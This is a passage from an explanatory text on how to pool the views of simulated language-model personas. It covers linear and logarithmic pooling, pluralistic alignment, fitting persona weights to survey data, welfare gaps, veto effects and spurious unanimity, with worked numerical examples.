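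Some additions are acceptable. If one perspective gives the rent and another the wages, their total is new but follows from the texts. The corrected answers in Jayalath and colleagues' experiment were also new, and a rule against additions would have removed them. For mathematics, a designer can allow additions and check the results. For a summary of what the personas think, the designer should remove any addition that doesn't follow from the texts, since readers will otherwise attribute it to a persona that never said it.

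The synthesis also needs a check for contradictions, because claims that each have majority support can still contradict one another. This problem, the discursive dilemma, can arise in texts as well as in votes.

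## Combining perspectives that differ in values

A text can represent every persona faithfully without settling whose view should prevail. If one persona holds that animals have rights and another that only people do, no later event will show which was right. Fitted weights, seed questions and recalibration can't resolve this kind of disagreement because they all compare reports with known answers.

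*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) calls an answer correct if it can be conclusively verified or if an overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is merely reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Most moral and political questions have several reasonable answers, so a designer needs a fair rule rather than an accurate one.

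Personas that differ in values can also disagree about facts. Two personas that disagree about a carbon tax may differ both on how much it would cut emissions and on how much future generations matter. Someone can eventually check the effect on emissions, so it helps to ask for the two judgments separately.

### The procedural case for averaging

The linear pool gives each persona a fixed share of influence. If a persona with a weight of 0.2 raises its support for an option by ten points, the combined support rises by two points, whatever the other personas report. Dietrich and List also connect eventwise independence with the democratic idea that a group's opinion on an issue should depend only on its members' opinions on that issue.

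They also distinguish a compromise, which members adopt only when they act for the group, from a consensus, which they accept as their own opinion. An average of moral views makes more sense as a compromise, in which case a result of 60% measures support within the panel, not the probability that the option is morally right.

Weighting personas equally can be unfair to the people they represent. If the designer writes three personas for one group and one for another group of the same size, the first group gets three times the influence. As with near-copies, the remedy is to divide each group's weight among its personas, but on value questions no later outcome will reveal the mistake.

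### One answer, a random answer or the whole range

Suppose ten personas advise a school on mobile phones. Six want a ban and four want no rules. Each persona values its favourite policy at 1 and the opposite policy at 0. All ten value a third policy, phones in lockers during lessons, at 0.8.

A system could return this compromise, which is worth 0.8 to everybody. It could instead pick a persona at random and return that persona's favourite, which has an expected value of 0.6 for the six and 0.4 for the four. Here everyone does better with the compromise. If the lockers were worth only 0.5 to everybody, the six would do better with the random draw and the four with the compromise. Some disagreements have no acceptable middle option. To check for this, the designer can ask each persona separately whether it could accept the proposed compromise. If most refuse, the compromise is a midpoint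 that satisfies few of the personas, if any.

The random draw also gives the minority 40% of the decisions when the same question comes up repeatedly, whereas a majority vote would give it none. A persona can't gain by exaggerating, because its chance of selection depends only on its weight. On questions with right answers, the draw can't beat the best persona on average, but this limitation doesn't apply when there is no right answer.

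The main problem with drawing a persona at random is that each user sees only one result. Someone who asks for moral advice may mistake a minority view for the system's considered judgment, and a colleague may get the opposite advice. The system should therefore tell users that it drew the answer at random. It should also draw one persona for a whole set of connected questions, because with a new draw for each question it could defend a right in one answer and deny it in the next.

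The third possibility is to report how many personas hold each view: six favour a ban, four favour no rules, and all ten could accept lockers. This hides the least information, but the school still has to decide. If the output lists views without their level of support, a reader may also take a view with 5% support to be as common as one with 95%. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating the support for each answer, but note that language models struggled with this in 2024. A persona system can avoid this difficulty by counting the stored answers.

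The same paper defines three kinds of *pluralism*, the ability of an AI system to represent diverse values:

- An *Overton-pluralistic* model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public considers acceptable at a given time.
- A *steerably pluralistic* model answers faithfully from whichever perspective the user or designer specifies.
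- A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

The first corresponds to reporting the spread and the third to a random draw. The second, steering, needs no pooling because somebody chooses the perspective. None of the three is a compromise, so a system can be pluralistic in all three ways and still have no method for reaching a joint decision.

Each kind also requires someone to decide which views to admit, for example by defining what counts as reasonable or which perspectives users may request. A distributional model often repeats harmful views if they are common, unless the designer first limits the range of views. Sorensen and colleagues add that such a model's randomness is undesirable when its behaviour has to be tightly controlled.

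### Whether the panel resembles the public

The share of personas that support a policy is weak evidence of public opinion unless the panel resembles the public. Whether it does is a factual question rather than a question of values, so surveys can answer it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) names OpinionsQA and GlobalOpinionsQA as two widely used survey benchmarks for measuring this resemblance.

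*Prompts to Proxies* (Wang, Khoo and Wang, 2025) describes a system meant to reproduce a population's survey answers without copying its demographics. The system generates up to 300 personas from attributes such as ideology and disposition, adding more of the kinds whose answers vary most. Using 85% of the survey questions, a regression then picks a small set of personas and weights them so that their combined answers match the survey's results. The remaining questions are used to test the match.

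The test used 14 waves of the American Trends Panel, a national survey by the Pew Research Center. The table shows the average squared error in the share of people choosing each option, and its square root, which is roughly the size of a typical error. All three sets of personas had fitted weights.

| Personas | Squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Varied by attributes | 0.014 | 12 points |
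| Written by a model asked for diverse profiles | 0.025 | 16 points |
| Based on US census data | 0.029 | 17 points |

The census-based personas did worst, although they were meant to look most like the population. That fits the earlier finding that demographic descriptions don't reliably improve the match with survey answers.

The weights mattered even more. When Wang and colleagues replaced the fitted weights with a simple average on one wave about science, the squared error rose from 0.0087 to 0.0332, which means the typical error roughly doubled, from 9 percentage points to 18. A panel with equal weights might report 60% support for something that only 42% of the public supports. A random draw from such a panel would give some groups far more or less than their share.

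Fitted weights don't show how many people hold each persona's views. Several different sets of personas can reproduce the same survey results, and the regression may give a persona weight only because its answers offset another's errors. The weights also apply only to further questions in the same survey, not to every moral question a user might ask.

Matching is hardest where populations differ. In the World Values Survey, the squared error was about 0.015 for the United States and Great Britain but 0.024 for Hong Kong. Personas written for the United States and reweighted to fit Hong Kong's answers had a lower overall error than personas written for Hong Kong. But the Hong Kong personas more often matched better on questions where the two populations differed strongly. An average over all questions can therefore hide failures on the questions for which someone would want a local panel.

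More elaborate systems don't always cover the range of views better. In Modular Pluralism, several models trained on different communities comment on a question, and another model combines their comments. *VITAL* (2025), a benchmark of health questions, found that plain prompting consistently covered the range of views better than this method. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to give several defensible views, without a separate summarizing model. However, a system can cover the range of views without representing them in the right proportions, so success at one is no evidence of success at the other.

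### Whether everyone can gain from pooling

Fairness might also mean that nobody loses by joining the panel. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, studied when this is possible. They describe a neural network as a combination of smaller agents, each of which is a probability distribution over outcomes, and they take the logarithm of an agent's probability for an outcome as the outcome's value to that agent. The *welfare gap* of perspective i under a pool P is

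$$\Delta_i = \sum_x P(x)\log P_i(x) - \sum_x P_i(x)\log P_i(x)$$

The first sum is the perspective's expected welfare if the pool determines the outcome, and the second is its expected welfare if the perspective alone determines the outcome. A positive gap means the perspective gains from the pool.

With two outcomes, the formula simplifies. If the perspective gives "yes" a probability of pᵢ and the pool gives it P, then

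$$\Delta_i = (P-p_i)\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

A perspective that favours "yes" gains only if the pool gives "yes" a higher probability than that perspective did. If two perspectives give "yes" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, the logarithmic pool gives 0.71, so the first gains 0.04 and the second loses 0.12. If they instead give 0.3 and 0.8, the pool gives 0.57 and both lose. Lee and colleagues prove that with two outcomes and two differing perspectives, no logarithmic pool makes one better off without making the other worse off.

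The proof relies on the pool lying between the two reports, so the result doesn't extend to every pooling rule. For example, with an even prior, the multiplicative pool turns 0.6 and 0.8 into 0.86, which is higher than both reports, and both personas gain.

A linear pool can't benefit some perspectives without harming others, however many outcomes there are. The weighted average of the welfare gaps equals the perspectives' average entropy, minus the pool's entropy, minus the average divergence of the pool from the perspectives. When the perspectives differ, the pool's entropy is greater than their average entropy, and the divergences are never negative. The average gap is therefore negative, and at least one perspective is worse off.

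With three or more outcomes, a logarithmic pool can benefit every persona, for example when two personas mostly agree on A but have different second choices.

| | A | B | C | Each persona's welfare gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | |
| Persona 2 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | |
| Linear pool | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 | +0.04 |

The logarithmic pool moves probability from the disputed options to the shared favourite, but this doesn't work for every group. If one persona assigns the three options probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another assigns them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, both lose under any positive weights. Lee and colleagues prove that such groups exist for any number of perspectives, for example when each is nearly certain of a different outcome.

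A group can also gain overall while part of it loses. Lee and colleagues show that a designer can replace one persona with two more specific ones without changing the pooled distribution, and that one of the two may lose even though the original persona gained. A panel with a single "rural voter" could seem to benefit every persona only because nobody modelled farmers and commuters separately.

### Whether log-probability measures welfare

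These results depend on log-probability being a good measure of what a perspective wants. Oddly, a persona's best outcome under this measure isn't its own distribution. A persona that reports 60% for one option and 40% for another gains 0.16 if the system always returns the first rather than matching its distribution. That may be right if the persona prefers the first option. But if it thinks two groups should receive a scarce good 60% and 40% of the time, the formula still records a gain when one group gets everything.

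The measure also makes little sense for forecasts, because a persona that puts the chance of war at 90% doesn't usually want a war. Lee and colleagues take the link between prediction and preference from active inference, a theory in which agents act to bring about what they predict. The link fits a model's distribution over its next words better, because those probabilities determine what the model writes.

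If the ordinary log score were used instead, no persona could gain from pooling, whatever the rule or the number of outcomes. The measure would then be the pool's expected log score under the persona's own probabilities, the sum of Pᵢ(x) log P(x). Because the log score is proper, this sum is highest when the pool equals the persona's report.

Lee and colleagues' first theorem also shows how much depends on the premise that welfare equals log-probability. Without that premise, everyone can gain even with two outcomes. Suppose two personas each give 90% to a different outcome, and each wants the outcome it considers unlikely. An equal-weight pool, whether linear or logarithmic, gives both outcomes 50%, so both personas expect to do better.

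The theorems are therefore weak evidence about fairness between moral views. To check whether a pool benefits every persona, a designer can ask each one to rate the possible outputs, then compare that persona's expected rating under the pool with its expected rating under a random draw. The draw is also a more reasonable baseline than full control of the output, because at most one persona could have full control.

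### Who gains from a veto

The logarithmic pool lets any one persona block an option by assigning it a probability of zero. Lee and colleagues see this as protection for members who absolutely detest an outcome. A probability close enough to zero can have nearly the same effect, even if nine of ten equally weighted personas support the option at 90% and only the tenth opposes it.

| Tenth persona's report | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
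|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| 0.001 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| One in a million | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| One in a billion | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 0.81 | 0 |

Lowering a persona's probability from one in a million to one in a billion turns a clear majority into a narrow minority. A language model that writes such numbers is very unlikely to have measured the strength of a moral objection that precisely. In the linear pool, by contrast, a persona with a weight of 0.1 can move the result by at most ten percentage points.

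Dogmatic personas gain influence from this, while moderate personas and those whose moral views allow for doubt lose it. With many options, the rule also favours opposition over support, because a persona can block one option with a single tiny number but can make one win only by giving tiny numbers to all the others. The winner is often an option that no persona strongly opposes, which may be the status quo. Whoever writes the persona prompts also gains influence, since an instruction such as "never accepts any exception" can create a veto that nobody openly decided to grant.

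Some vetoes are justified. A panel on medical research might rightly reject any experiment without the subjects' consent, however many personas support it. But a designer who wants that protection should write it as an explicit rule, so others can see who may block what. For everything else, a minimum probability limits the effect of a veto. With a minimum of 1%, the pool in the example can't fall below 0.82.

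The designer can find hidden vetoes by removing each persona in turn and pooling again. In the example, removing the tenth persona, which reported a probability of one in a million, raises the logarithmic pool from 0.64 to 0.90.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Many decisions depend on both facts and values, so a panel has to combine its members' beliefs as well as their values. Combining either one separately can lead to averaging. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, prove very general versions of two older results. The first is that if a group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, the group's values must be a linear combination of the members' values. The second is that the corresponding condition for judgments of likelihood leads to linear pooling of beliefs.

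A problem arises when a group does both at once. Suppose an act benefits persona 1 if event E happens and persona 2 if it doesn't. Doing nothing is worth 0 to each persona.

| | Value if E happens | Value if it doesn't | Probability of E | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona 1 | +1 | −3 | 0.9 | +0.6 |
| Persona 2 | −3 | +1 | 0.1 | +0.6 |
| Average values, pooled beliefs | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | −1 |

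Both personas favour the act, but the panel rejects it. A different rule for pooling the beliefs wouldn't change the result, because the averaged value is −1 whether or not E happens.

If the designer weights the personas unequally but uses the same weights for beliefs and values, the panel approves the act only when one persona has about 90% of the weight. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) prove a general version of this problem in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*. They assume that the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and its values only on its members' values. They also require the group to adopt any belief that all members share and never to choose an option when everyone prefers another. Under these conditions, one member's beliefs must determine the group's beliefs.

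The panel could respect the unanimous preference by averaging the two expected values, which gives +0.6. But this average weights persona 1's gain by a probability of 90% and persona 2's loss by 10%, although both happen in the same event. Whatever happens, one persona gains 1 and the other loses 3.

The *Pareto principle* holds that if all members of society prefer one option to another, society should too. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls unanimity *spurious* if people share a preference but not the reasons for it, and argues that such agreement has no moral force. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, illustrates the idea with an example in which all citizens want their state to leave a union. Some want the country to be open to the world, others want it to be isolated, and each group expects independence to bring what it wants. At least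 one group will be disappointed.

The best case for respecting agreement between people who have opposite reasons is that they may have a right to make their own mistakes. Two adults who bet their own money against each other on a football match agree to the bet for opposite reasons, and few people would stop them because of that. Mongin accepts a related distinction between preferences and democratic decisions. If citizens unanimously elect a president, the result is legitimate even if they voted for incompatible reasons.

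Neither point applies to simulated personas, which have no money to risk and have cast no vote on anyone's behalf. Their agreement is useful only as a reason for the user to act. In the example it is a poor reason, because at least one persona is badly wrong about E. The system should reject the act or explain the disagreement about E, not report that all perspectives support the act. If the personas stand for real people who will bear the consequences, those people can still decide to take the bet themselves.

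A designer can easily detect spurious agreement by checking whether there is a single probability of E at which every persona would favour the act. This requires collecting probabilities and values separately, not just asking each persona whether to act. Here there is no such probability, because persona 1 favours the act only above 75% and persona 2 only below 25%. If both personas instead valued the act at +1 when E happens and −3 otherwise, and gave E probabilities of 80% and 90%, they would still favour it if a discussion of the facts brought them both to 85%.

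Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler avoid the impossibility by requiring the group to respect unanimity only when the members agree on the relevant probabilities. The group must then average both values and beliefs. Dietrich objects that such a group can still respond irrationally to new information, and shows this with a version of their duel example.

Two gentlemen are considering a duel, and each believes he has an 85% chance of winning. The first values winning at 1 and losing at −5, while the second values winning at 1 and losing at 0. Both want to fight, but averaging their beliefs and values gives the duel a value of −0.75, so as a group they should refuse. They then learn that the second man doesn't have a superior weapon. If the group averages their updated beliefs, the duel is worth −0.19 and it should still refuse. If it instead updates the average of their original beliefs, the duel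 is worth +0.08 and it should fight.

Pooling the beliefs logarithmically gives +0.01 in either order, because the logarithmic pool is externally Bayesian. Suppose the group must behave like one rational agent and respect unanimous preferences whenever everybody has the same beliefs. Dietrich proves that, under a continuity condition and except when there are exactly two possible states of the world, the group must then average the values and pool the beliefs logarithmically.

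That combination gives each persona a fixed share of influence over the values, but it lets a single persona decide a question of fact for the whole panel, for example by being certain that the second man can't win. The probabilities therefore need the same check for near-zero reports as the moral views do. The result also depends on how the designer scales the values, because multiplying all of one persona's values by ten leaves its own choices unchanged but gives it ten times the influence on the average. Dietrich sets each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1 before applying the weights. This keeps a persona from gaining influence through inflated numbers, but it also treats a mild preference and a matter of life and death as equally strong if each is the most that a persona has at stake.

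Agreeing on a range of probabilities doesn't remove the conflict either. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) considers people who hold a set of possible probabilities instead of a single number, which can leave their preferences incomplete. Even if they all hold the same set, a version of the Pareto principle for incomplete preferences is incompatible with respecting their tastes.
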